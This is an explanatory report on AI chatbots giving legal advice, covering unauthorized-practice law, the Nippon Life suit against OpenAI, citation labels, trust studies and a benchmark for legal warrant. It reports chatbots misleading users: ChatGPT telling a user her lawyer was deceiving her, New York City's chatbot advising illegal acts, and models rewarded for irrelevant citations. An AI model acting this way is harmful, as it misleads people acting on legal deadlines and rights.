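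Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as an aid to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are compatible on the contract claim, which depends on what the defendant knew and wanted, because a tool can be useful without wanting anything. They are harder to reconcile on the licensing claim, because Illinois courts look at the service somebody received, and a Rule 60(b) motion is legal work however the software produced it. Nippon Life's argument about knowledge looks weak, though, since automated monitoring of millions of chats doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about one settlement in Illinois.

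The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026, and a ruling could easily leave the main question open. A court dismissed an Illinois law firm's suit against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", because the firm lacked standing (Hickey, *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*).

The case is also an awkward test of rules that exist to protect clients, because the plaintiff is the user's opponent and its losses are its own defense costs. Dela Torre may have been harmed most, because she gave up a lawyer whose answer was right. The worst thing ChatGPT told her was arguably its judgement on her lawyer's motives, rather than anything about law, and it is not clear that a ban on tailored legal advice would have stopped it.

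In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga quotes the lawyer Eran Kahana, who argues that the case depends on what a system "is built to refuse" and that OpenAI built no such refusals. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Kahana treats the case as one about a defective product. That approach has an advantage for laypeople because a court would ask whether the design was reasonably safe, which would favor an assistant that asked for the state and checked the statute over one that guessed. Under a licensing rule, the careful assistant may be in a worse position because it has done more of a lawyer's work.

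### Free speech and false advertising

Some organisations have argued that UPL rules violate the constitutional right to free speech. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to help New Yorkers sued by debt collectors fill in a one-page answer form. It sued the state's attorney general in January 2022 to prevent enforcement of the rules, and that May a federal judge ruled in its favour.

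According to Hickey, the appeal court held in September 2025 that the judge had applied too demanding a standard, strict scrutiny, and sent the case back for review under one that is easier for the state to meet. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal and the lower court dismissed the case. Upsolve has indicated that it will appeal again, but for now its volunteers can't give this help. At least in New York, a developer who hopes that free speech will protect a chatbot's tailored answers has less to rely on than in 2022.

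In early 2024, South Carolina's supreme court approved a similar programme for a provisional three years. The state's branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, trains volunteers to guide tenants facing eviction. It first challenged the state's UPL statute in federal court, arguing that it chilled speech. At the federal judge's suggestion, it then went to the state supreme court, where it dropped the free speech argument and asked for permission to run the programme. It offered supervision by lawyers, regular review of each volunteer's work and data on the results. Upsolve's volunteers would have had no supervising lawyers, as the appeal court mentioned in its decision.

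The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay without having to decide what counts as practising law. In its September 2024 complaint, it alleged that the company had advertised a substitute for a human lawyer without testing whether its service performed like one. The final order, issued in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. A customer had also sued in California over documents he called unusable, and the company settled for an undisclosed sum.

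This approach covers what providers promise about their chatbots, not the answers the chatbots give. It doesn't discourage a chatbot from asking where a tenant lives, but it also does nothing about a wrong deadline if the provider promised little.

### What the states are changing

New York has come closest to regulating chatbots' legal answers directly. Its Senate Bill S7263 originally would have barred chatbot operators from giving "substantive" responses that would be unauthorized practice if a human gave them, and would have let users sue (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, presents it as a measure against chatbots that pose as doctors or lawyers (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). A New York State Bar Association committee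 backed it in *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026).

The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the text covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess where lawful information ended. That version would have given developers a strong reason to keep answers generic, because any tailored answer could lead to a lawsuit.

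The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), as amended on 26 May 2026, is much narrower. It prohibits operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and an operator is not liable if a user deliberately bypasses its safeguards. An assistant that states New York's deadline without posing as a lawyer would probably comply.

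The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and it has stayed there, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). If it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends at the end of the year, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

In September 2025, by contrast, Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the state's rules on unauthorized practice, adopted a policy of ordinarily not pursuing the developers of legal-help tools. Bednarz and colleagues call it the first policy of its kind. Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* summarises the ABA Journal's account of the policy's conditions, which include supervision by lawyers and a clear statement that the developer is not a lawyer. The policy expires after three years.

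A general chatbot with no supervising lawyer would probably not qualify. The policy is also only a statement about enforcement. Bednarz and colleagues warn that such a policy doesn't change the law, can't serve as a defence in a civil suit and doesn't bind other authorities. The policy would not have stopped a company like Nippon Life from suing in Colorado.

Long before chatbots, a Texas court held that a legal software package was unauthorized practice. The legislature then excluded software from the definition, provided the product clearly states that it is no substitute for an attorney. It wrote the exemption for programs that filled in forms, and a court might or might not extend it to a chatbot that argues with a user's former lawyer. Other reforms concern people rather than software, and Bednarz and colleagues count seven states that have authorised new kinds of trained helpers who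 are not lawyers.

Rules on the unauthorized practice of law vary by state, which is a problem for a developer with users in every state. Most US jurisdictions treat unauthorized practice as both a civil and a criminal matter, and a bar committee, a court agency or a prosecutor may enforce the rules. The developer has to know a user's state to learn which rule applies, so it would have reason to ask even if it wanted only to comply.

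### England and Wales, and Germany

England and Wales have far fewer restrictions. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. General legal advice is not reserved, so an assistant, a neighbour or a company may tell the Leeds tenant which defence looks best. Some fields are exceptions, such as immigration, where advisers need authorisation.

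The reserved activities still matter when an assistant acts for someone. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, which takes small debt claims through the courts, as a law firm. Garfield AI is therefore accountable to that regulator, unlike ChatGPT. Someone who gets bad advice from an unregulated chatbot can't complain to the Legal Ombudsman.

German law is stricter. Its Legal Services Act (*Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz*) covers any activity in another person's specific matter that requires a legal examination of the individual case, and allows it outside court only where a statute gives permission. Free advice to strangers requires a qualified lawyer's guidance. But in 2021 the Federal Court of Justice allowed Smartlaw, a program that assembles contracts from a user's answers to fixed questions. The court compared it with a book of forms because the publisher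 had written the questions and text for typical cases, not for a particular customer's case. That comparison is harder to apply to a chatbot that responds to a tenant's own account of a dispute.

UPL rules don't seem to be the main cause of vague or misleading answers. If they were, assistants should do better on English law than on American law, but Curran and colleagues found major errors more often in answers for London than in those for Los Angeles. The comparison isn't clean, because the models had probably seen more Californian law in training, but it does show that permission to give advice isn't enough to make the advice good.

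### Protection and access

The case for restricting legal advice starts with the fact that laypeople seldom know whether a confident answer is right until it is too late. Lawyers have to be competent, keep confidences and answer to a regulator, and a client who loses a home through a lawyer's mistake can usually claim compensation. A chatbot's user has few of these protections. Bad filings also harm other people, because courts and opponents have to read them. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Judges already punish some bad filings. Pierga mentions a Missouri litigant who had to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases.

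The case for access starts with how many people go without a lawyer. More than 75% of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one side without one, according to Bednarz and colleagues, and over 100 million Americans earn too much for free legal aid but too little to pay for a lawyer. To close the gap with free work, each US lawyer would have to go from about 30 hours of it a year to more than 900. Restrictions on who can give legal help have also served lawyers' interests. Bednarz and colleagues cite research on American motoring clubs, which handled tens of thousands of members' claims a year until bar associations forced them to stop during the Depression, although there was no documented evidence that consumers had suffered. Complaints about unauthorized practice still often come from lawyers rather than dissatisfied customers.

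Both sides have an interest. Bar associations represent the people who would face the competition, and IAALS, one of the two bodies behind the toolkit, campaigns for reform. The toolkit is fairly open about how limited the data still is on what happens to consumers after reforms. It is less convincing when it treats tools built for legal help as safe and general chatbots as risky, because the chatbot New York City built specifically for business owners told them to break the law.

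The case for protection depends on what help a person would otherwise have. It is strong for Dela Torre, whose alternative to ChatGPT was a lawyer who had already given the right answer. But a tenant with a deadline in ten court days and no money for a lawyer may have no other help, and withholding the date would not protect them. This suggests restricting assistants by the risk of the task rather than by whether the answer mentions the user's facts. An assistant could count a deadline from a checked rule, but telling someone to reject a settlement, or that their lawyer is deceiving them, would require a human.

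### Usage policies and disclaimers

AI companies' own rules on legal advice have less effect than they seem to. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI published a usage policy that prohibits using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. News outlets reported that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal and medical advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the rule was not new and that the model would behave as before.

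Nippon Life relies on the same change, alleging that nothing in ChatGPT's terms prohibited such use before that date and that OpenAI was therefore complicit. But OpenAI's earlier policies already restricted tailored legal advice without professional review, at least for developers who built on its models. The wording fits a business that passes ChatGPT's output on to clients better than a tenant asking about their own home. In either case, the policy governs users' conduct and doesn't change what the model writes.

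Anthropic's 2025 policy is aimed more clearly at organisations. Those that use Claude to give consumers legal guidance should disclose the use of AI and have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches anyone. A legal aid body can review letters this way but not a live chat at midnight, so a strict reading would rule out the most useful form of the service.

Disclaimers have some legal effect. In Texas, the exemption applies only if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for an attorney, and Colorado's policy also requires disclosure. OpenAI cites its users' agreement in its defence, but such an agreement doesn't bind someone who never signed it, such as Nippon Life. A disclaimer also doesn't turn advice into information where the legal test is what the service does. The New York bill expressly provides that telling users they are talking to a machine would not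 remove an operator's liability.

A standard disclaimer such as "This is not legal advice" does very little for the reader, because it appears under correct and incorrect answers alike and doesn't show which sentence to check. It can also mislead if a developer treats it as a replacement for finding the right state's law. New York City's chatbot even contradicted its own warning.

A useful warning includes the assumption that could make the answer wrong and a way to check it. For the tenant in Los Angeles, the assistant could write: "I counted 10 court days from 9 November, assuming someone handed you the papers in person. If they came another way, the deadline may be different. The court clerk can confirm it, and it's safer to file before the last day." Clerks also give this kind of help, and the tenant can act on it the same afternoon.

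## Showing where an answer came from

Most assistants put a small number, icon or link after a sentence to show its source. A layperson with a court deadline can't tell from that marker alone whether the rule covers their home and the dates in their case.

### Links, citations, quotations and provenance

A link points to a page but doesn't show which statement in the answer the page is supposed to support. A citation attaches a named source to a particular statement, as when "Civil Code section 1950.5(h)(1)" follows a sentence about deposits. A quoted passage adds the source's own words, which the reader can compare with the claim without leaving the answer. Full provenance also includes who published the passage, which place and dates it covers, and when the assistant looked at it.

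Existing products mostly offer links and citations. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined nine assistants in July 2025. All nine placed references inside the text, eight showed a clickable address, seven showed a preview on hover, and five used bare numbers. Ouyang and Narechania sorted what each reference displayed into numbers, addresses, text and icons, with no separate category for the place or period a source covers. On phones, Google's AI Overviews may show no sources until the user taps to see more (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*).

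### Sources that shaped the answer and sources added later

A source shaped an answer if the answer would have been different without it. In the usual form of retrieval, each passage the model receives has an identifier. The model places an identifier after a sentence, and the software turns it into a link. According to *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), the model often determines both what to search for and where to attach citations. A citation therefore doesn't prove that the passage determined the words. The model may generate "30 days" from its training and attach whichever passage seems closest.

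An assistant can also write its answer first and look for sources afterwards. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues built a system like this for an experiment. It sent each question to ChatGPT, cut the reply to three sentences, searched Google for that text, and attached the top result or the top five. Participants saw ordinary numbered citations, so nothing showed them that the answer had come before its sources.

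This method is risky for legal questions because a search for the answer tends to find pages that agree with it. If the model has wrongly written that a California landlord has 30 days to return a deposit, the search may find another state's page with a 30-day limit. A later search is more useful if the assistant searches for the user's question and location, and corrects the answer if the law it finds is different. A page found this way can give a claim legal warrant, since warrant depends on what the source supports, not when the assistant found it. But the assistant should describe the page as confirming the answer, not as the basis for it.

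Sources can also shape an answer without appearing in it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages an assistant visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the citations as a complete record. For example, an assistant might suggest that a tenant hire a lawyer, based on a law firm's page, but link only to the court's website.

Some answers show no source. In the audit *Synthetic Sources?*, 252 of 2,848 answers from four AI search engines had no citations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found no citations in 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions, and the Overviews were less likely to cite anything when the question was longer, more complex or riskier. If the same is true of legal questions, a tenant who describes an eviction in detail is less likely to see a source than someone who asks what "eviction" means.

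### A label for one claim

An assistant can put full provenance in a short label beside each consequential claim. Take the tenant in Bristol whose landlord gave a section 21 notice on 20 April 2026, and suppose the tenant asks on 10 July how long the landlord has to go to court. The claim and its label could look like this:

> **Your landlord can use this notice to apply to court until 31 July 2026.**
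>
> Source: UK government guide for tenants (explains the law but is not the law)
> Publisher sells: nothing
> Place: England
> Applies to: section 21 notices given before 1 May 2026
> Checked: 10 July 2026
> Passage: "can usually only apply to court until 31 July 2026"

Each field needs its own method, and each can be wrong.

| Field | How the assistant fills it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
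| Publisher and type | From the web address, the page itself and a list of known publishers | The website's owner may not have written the page, or the assistant may present a guide as the law |
| What the publisher sells | From the publisher's own website | "Nothing" can hide another stake, as when a tax office explains how to pay a disputed bill |
| Place | From the text of the page | The government's website serves the whole UK, so an assistant that relies on the address may put "UK" |
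| Date in force | From the law's start date and transitional rules | The assistant may use the date of the page's last update |
| Date checked | The software records when it fetched the page | A copy stored weeks ago may get today's date |
| Passage | The software copies it and confirms that the words match | The words may be genuine but omit an exception in the next paragraph |

The claim leaves out the word "usually", which is in the sample's passage. The word matters because the notice's own time limit, usually six months, can run out first. For a notice given on 20 April, that limit falls in October, so the claim is right for this tenant, but only because the assistant checked this. For someone with a notice from December 2025, the same claim would probably be wrong, even though the passage is the same.

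For a law firm's page, the second field might read "legal representation for landlords". This information matters most when the claim is about whether to hire a lawyer.

The software should fill as many fields as it can from its record of the search. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the same assistant may generate a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence. If the model writes the whole label, it can invent a publisher or a quotation, and the label will still look genuine. Ordinary code can record the page's address and the time of the visit, and check that the quoted words appear on the page. Identifying the place, the date in force and the publisher's business takes judgement, so a model will usually have to propose those entries. The assistant should put "not confirmed" where it can't support an entry.

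The label also has to make sense to someone who has never seen it before. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) observes that labels such as "Highly Cited" rarely explain where they come from or what they mean. "Trusted source" and "official" have the same weakness. "Explains the law but is not the law" is longer, but a tenant can understand it without help.

### When AI wrote the cited page

A publisher's name doesn't tell the reader who wrote the page or whether it was AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites and collected 26,266 cited pages. Of the 19,154 pages whose text could be extracted, a detection tool called Pangram classified 3,056 as AI-generated, which is the 16% mentioned earlier. The share was 7.3% for pages cited by ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

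The true share is probably higher, because in the researchers' initial test the tool missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. It flagged none of the 200 texts written by people. Those texts all dated from before 2022, so the test shows little about how the tool treats a page that a person wrote recently and tidied up with AI.

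Some of the flagged pages were on government websites, mostly earth.gov and PubMed Central. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed Central as an archive of journal articles, so the government hosts those pages but didn't write them. A label based on the web address would name the US government as the publisher of a paper by university researchers. The same mistake can happen when a court's website hosts a leaflet from a local bar association.

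An AI-written page may still be accurate, and a lawyer may have checked it, but readers can rarely tell from the page. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages for a disclosure of AI use and found none. Adding "AI-written" to a source's label because a detector flagged the page would be unfair to some publishers and would miss many others. The assistant can instead name the lawyer who wrote or reviewed a guide, or say that the page names none. For a deadline, it is better to cite the statute from the legislature's own site, because it then matters much less who drafted the surrounding explanation.

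### How citations affect trust

People tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, even bad ones. In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Some of those who saw citations were randomly assigned ones taken from other participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations significantly more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted those answers less than ones with valid citations. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

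A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), found that reference links raised trust in AI search answers by the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. Its 4,927 participants were representative of US adults. The two studies' results may differ because a random link often leads somewhere plainly unrelated, while an invented one can look right. Links raised trust significantly on three of the nine topics tested, including inflation, but not on the other six, which included gun control and vaccines. None of the topics was a personal legal problem.

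*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI search answers to their own question. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, an AI checker judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with a preference for the answer (coefficient 0.273) almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285). This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Still, a developer who trains a model on such votes could teach it to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

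Experts who can open the sources seem less impressed by a large number of citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between scientific answers. Each standard deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Laypeople with legal problems are more like the voters in Search Arena than these researchers.

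How often a model cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but 93.7% of its answers were accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was accurate in 85.0%. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship between citation and accuracy.

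### How often people open sources

People say they check AI answers, but they seldom open the sources. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Of these, 94.7% reported checking answers some of the time, and 39 people said they never did. Looking up more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods.

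In browsing records from 900 US adults through March 2025, however, Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also clicked ordinary results less often when an Overview appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15%). The 1% may be slightly low because the researchers counted only the first three links and collected the Overviews in April, after the searches, and the sources in an Overview can change from one search to the next. The records also cover every kind of search, and someone facing eviction has more reason to check a source than someone looking up a film.

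People look at sources more when they don't have to leave the answer. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. They gave each person one of five displays, including one that hid the sources.

| Display | Hovers on sources per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
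| Card that appears on hovering | 5.2 | 0.32 |

When source details were always visible, hovering rose to 26.7 times per person for a list below the answer and 24.0 for a sidebar, but people still rarely clicked. Some of those hovers were probably accidental, because visible cards take up more of the screen. People who saw the sidebar also moved further towards agreeing with the claim they were researching, so displaying sources prominently can persuade readers.

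In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants hovered over a citation to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. When they checked a random citation, their trust in the answer did not differ significantly from their trust in answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Checking therefore seems to remove unwarranted trust in cited answers, but people rarely do it. Warren and colleagues summarise a similar result from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people who verified the sources were better at telling when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong ones.

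These findings support putting the passage in the answer itself. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found a preference for excerpts attached to specific claims, because these take less effort to check. One person said they would click a link, but probably not when in a rush.

### Whether labels change people's judgement

The closest evidence for law comes from experiments on advice with and without its author's name. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected one answer from ChatGPT and one from a lawyer to each of 18 problems about UK traffic, planning and property law for *Objection Overruled!*. In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

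| Was the author named? | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People preferred ChatGPT's advice to lawyers' advice when they didn't know who had written it, and a second experiment with 78 people found the same. When people knew the source, the difference was no longer significant, mostly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher. However, the evidence that knowing the source had this effect was weak. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two kinds of advice apart only slightly better than chance.

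The researchers didn't assess whether the advice was correct, so the ratings don't show whether anyone's preference was wise. In one worrying example, a homeowner asks about a fence after the council has objected to its colour. ChatGPT advises following the council's instructions and cites section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which is about agreements between developers and councils. The lawyer explains that a fence usually needs no planning permission if it meets height limits, and that rules on colour would apply only in special cases, such as a conservation area. Both answers name legislation, and a layperson can't easily see that the section ChatGPT cites is irrelevant.

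Other experiments found that labels have small effects, and not always good ones. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. The indicators slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judging comments without a named source were slightly less confident about those with faulty reasoning. That difference was no longer significant when the comments had a source label, so a label may make people less likely to doubt faulty reasoning.

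Nobody seems to have tested how people with real legal problems respond to a label with place, date and publisher's interest. It might work better than source icons because it contains facts that a reader can compare with their own situation. It might also do nothing, or make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Who should do the checking

One objection to source labels is that they move the work of checking onto the people least able to do it, and the evidence supports much of this. Most people don't open sources, and Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree. A tenant who does open a statute may not notice that a definition three sections earlier excludes lodgers. A company could also use a label, like a disclaimer, to blame the reader for not checking.

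The objection is right about any check that needs legal skill or a search. The assistant must itself check every condition of legal warrant before it shows a consequential claim. This includes confirming that the quoted words appear in the source and reading the exceptions and definitions around them. If a check fails, the assistant should correct the claim or leave it out, rather than show it with a warning and rely on the reader to investigate. A label can raise trust whether or not the claim deserves it, so a developer who adds labels without these checks may make wrong answers more persuasive.

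A confidence percentage is a poor substitute for showing where an answer came from. Warren and colleagues' interviewees variously took the percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or the share that came from the source. One interviewee assumed that high confidence meant the system had checked the answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, colouring the text by the system's certainty lowered trust even when some of it was marked as highly certain. A statement such as "I couldn't confirm whether this changed in May" is more useful because it identifies which fact is in doubt.

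Some facts are still worth showing because the reader knows something the assistant doesn't. The tenant knows where the home is and can read the date on the notice, so they may notice from the place and date fields that the assistant misunderstood the question. The date checked matters when someone returns to an old conversation. A tenant who reopened the Bristol answer on 10 August would see that the assistant had last checked it a month earlier, before the landlord's deadline passed. Readers must also decide partly for themselves how much to trust a firm's advice, and they can do that only if they know what the firm sells.

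The label also helps advisers, who can check a claim much faster when they have the passage and date. This matters because most of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey also sought help elsewhere.

Many readers will skip the label, so the assistant should put the facts only they can confirm in the answer: "This applies if your home is in England and your landlord gave you the notice before 1 May 2026. Is that right?" The tenant can answer from the notice without opening a source or knowing any law.

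## Testing whether an assistant checks place, date and source

A developer who promises that an assistant checks the place, date and source behind a deadline has to test whether it does. Developers can't learn this from most existing tests of legal AI, because those tests never involve changing one of these facts and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### What accuracy and citation checks miss

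An assistant that gives everyone California's deposit rule would score 100% on questions about deposits in California, but it would misinform every tenant in Texas. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* points out that most research on legal AI starts from a known setting, so the model never has to work out which jurisdiction the user's problem falls under. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, similarly criticize legal benchmarks for typically assuming that the applicable law has already been identified and won't change.

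Checking that cited sources exist catches invented sources but not the misuse of real ones. In the earlier example of an appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, the answer cited a real 30-day rule to someone who had 60 days. Taranukhin and Shwartz consider how that answer would score on two existing benchmarks. LegalHalBench measures whether a cited statute is real and relevant, and CitaLaw measures whether a citation matches its sentence. The answer would do well on LegalHalBench and at least partly pass CitaLaw, because the rule concerns appeal deadlines and contains the words "30 days".

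### How the warrant protocol scores an answer

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose scoring each consequential claim for legal warrant. Each test item is a record that holds the user's question and its legal context, including the place and date. It also lists the acceptable sources and rates how much harm a wrong answer could do. Grading has five steps:

1. The assistant answers the question.
2. A person or a model lists the consequential claims in the answer, and a legally trained reviewer checks the list.
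3. The grader links each claim to the source it cites or relies on, and looks that source up in a stored copy of the law for the item's date.
4. The grader labels how well the source supports the claim.
5. The grader labels what the answer did as a whole, such as stating a rule or asking for a missing fact.

Step 4 uses seven labels. Some of the examples here are invented.

| Support label | Meaning | Example |
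|---|---|---|
| Direct | The source states the claim and its conditions hold | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), cited for 60 days to appeal against a federal agency |
| Inferential | The claim follows through a definition or exception | A statute protects "tenants" and defines the word to include lodgers |
| Partial | The source supports only a narrower claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), cited for 30 days to appeal against a federal agency |
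| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | An article on the end of a legal test, cited to show that the test still applies |
| No address | The source is on the topic but silent on the claim | An agency's FAQ about appeals that gives no deadline |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply to this place, date, court or stage | Section 21, cited for a notice given in June 2026 |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none decides the point | Two courts disagree and neither binds the user's court |

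In step 5 the grader chooses from six acts: answer, narrow, ask, warn, correct a false premise, and abstain. A good reply often combines several. The score is F1, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of the reply's acts that are in the answer key) with recall (the share of the key's acts that are in the reply).

For example, the tenant with broken heating asks how many days they have to file a claim but doesn't name a place. If the key lists "narrow", "ask" and "warn", a reply that explains the usual steps and asks for the location but gives no warning has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Its F1 is 2 × (1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 0.8.

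A reply to a high-risk question scores zero if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law, however well it does otherwise. The same rule applies to unsupported claims about eligibility, which court to use, losing a right by waiting, custody, detention and immigration. A reply gets limited credit if it asks a useful question but also claims too much, or if it refuses everything when a narrower answer was available. A reply that asks for the state and also asserts an unsupported 30-day deadline seems to fall under both rules, so the test's designers would have to decide whether it gets zero or limited credit. Taranukhin and Shwartz want such rules in the grading guide before anyone sees the answers.

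They also weight errors by risk. The weighted error is the total weight of the unsupported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose a reply makes four supported background claims, each with a weight of 1, and states one unsupported deadline with a weight of 5. One claim in five is unsupported, or 20%, but the weighted error is 5/9, or 56%. If the deadline had a weight of 3, the weighted error would be 3/7, or 43%, so a test should report how much its results depend on the weights.

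The weighted error doesn't include omissions, such as a reply's failure to mention a free dispute scheme. A separate measure, claim recall, counts how many of the expected claims appear in the reply, but it reveals this omission only if someone included the scheme in the list of expected claims.

The obvious objection is the expert time required. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first release of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, plus time to prepare the stored sources and the guide. They base this on a small pilot, and hard questions could take longer.

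### A pilot with hand-written answers

The pilot used six questions: the Veterans Affairs appeal, the same appeal against a private company, the false premise about Justice Ginsburg, the overruled abortion test, a bankruptcy deadline, and the heating problem without a location. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three short answers to each question by hand. One stated the usual rule, one refused to help, and one gave only what the sources supported. They found 42 claim-source pairs in these 18 answers. The pilot did not test any deployed model.

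The table counts the summary labels they published for each whole answer.

| Kind of answer | Sources exist | Sources on topic | Warranted | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed to the sources | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

The refusals fail even though they contain nothing false, because the assistant could have said something useful in each case. In the first row, only the answer giving the 30-day deadline for the appeal against the private company passes.

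These rates don't estimate how often assistants give each kind of answer, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers to fit the categories. They also don't report whether independent graders would have chosen the same labels. The perfect score for existence is less impressive than it looks, because the heating answer that asserts 30 days cites nothing and passes by naming no fake source.

The pilot shows that a grader can distinguish a source that is real and relevant from one that supports the advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest next testing several public AI systems on 20 to 50 questions, with two graders for each answer. They accept that their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely led to a different outcome from existing measures.

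### What Stanford's experts look for

The warrant protocol came from computer scientists thinking about citations. The Stanford Legal Design Lab started with people who help the public. Hagan (2023), in *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help*, proposed 22 criteria for a good answer and had legal aid lawyers, court self-help staff and managers of legal help websites review them. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* sets out the current version, which also covers tone, layout and plain language. These criteria bear most closely on place and source:

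| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction-specific | Fits the user's state, county or city |
| Elicitation | Draws out missing facts, such as the user's location |
| No misrepresentation of procedure | Gets deadlines, steps, eligibility and court rules right |
| Legal expert source | Relies on a group run by people with legal training |
| Public interest source | Relies on a non-profit or government body that commercial interests don't mainly drive |
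| Local source | Relies on a group based in the user's area that knows its rules and services |

No criterion specifically covers whether a rule was in force on the relevant date, though giving an outdated rule would count as misrepresenting the law.

For Hagan's *Measuring What Matters*, 21 legal professionals ranked the criteria by importance and 46 members of the public tried AI tools. Both groups gave citations a low priority, since most users wanted to know what to do next. The experts considered procedural errors, such as wrong deadlines and court names, the most harmful. They also thought a partly true answer was more dangerous than a completely wrong one, because people are more likely to act on it. Hagan's summary gives no ranking for the three source criteria, so it doesn't show how much weight the experts gave to local or non-commercial publishers.

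Testing sources is consistent with the low ranking of citations, because a tenant may never open the statute but still depend on the assistant using the right one.

A harder disagreement concerns deadlines. Hagan argues that a slightly less precise answer can help more than an exact one if it tells people what to do. The example of a good answer says that tenants often have 7 days to respond to the court, warns that the number may differ, and links to local forms and a legal aid service. The veto applies to deadlines stated as settled law, so it probably wouldn't apply to this hedged answer. But a tenant whose limit is 5 days could read "often 7" and file late. It would be safer to keep the forms and the urgency but leave out the number until the tenant names a state.

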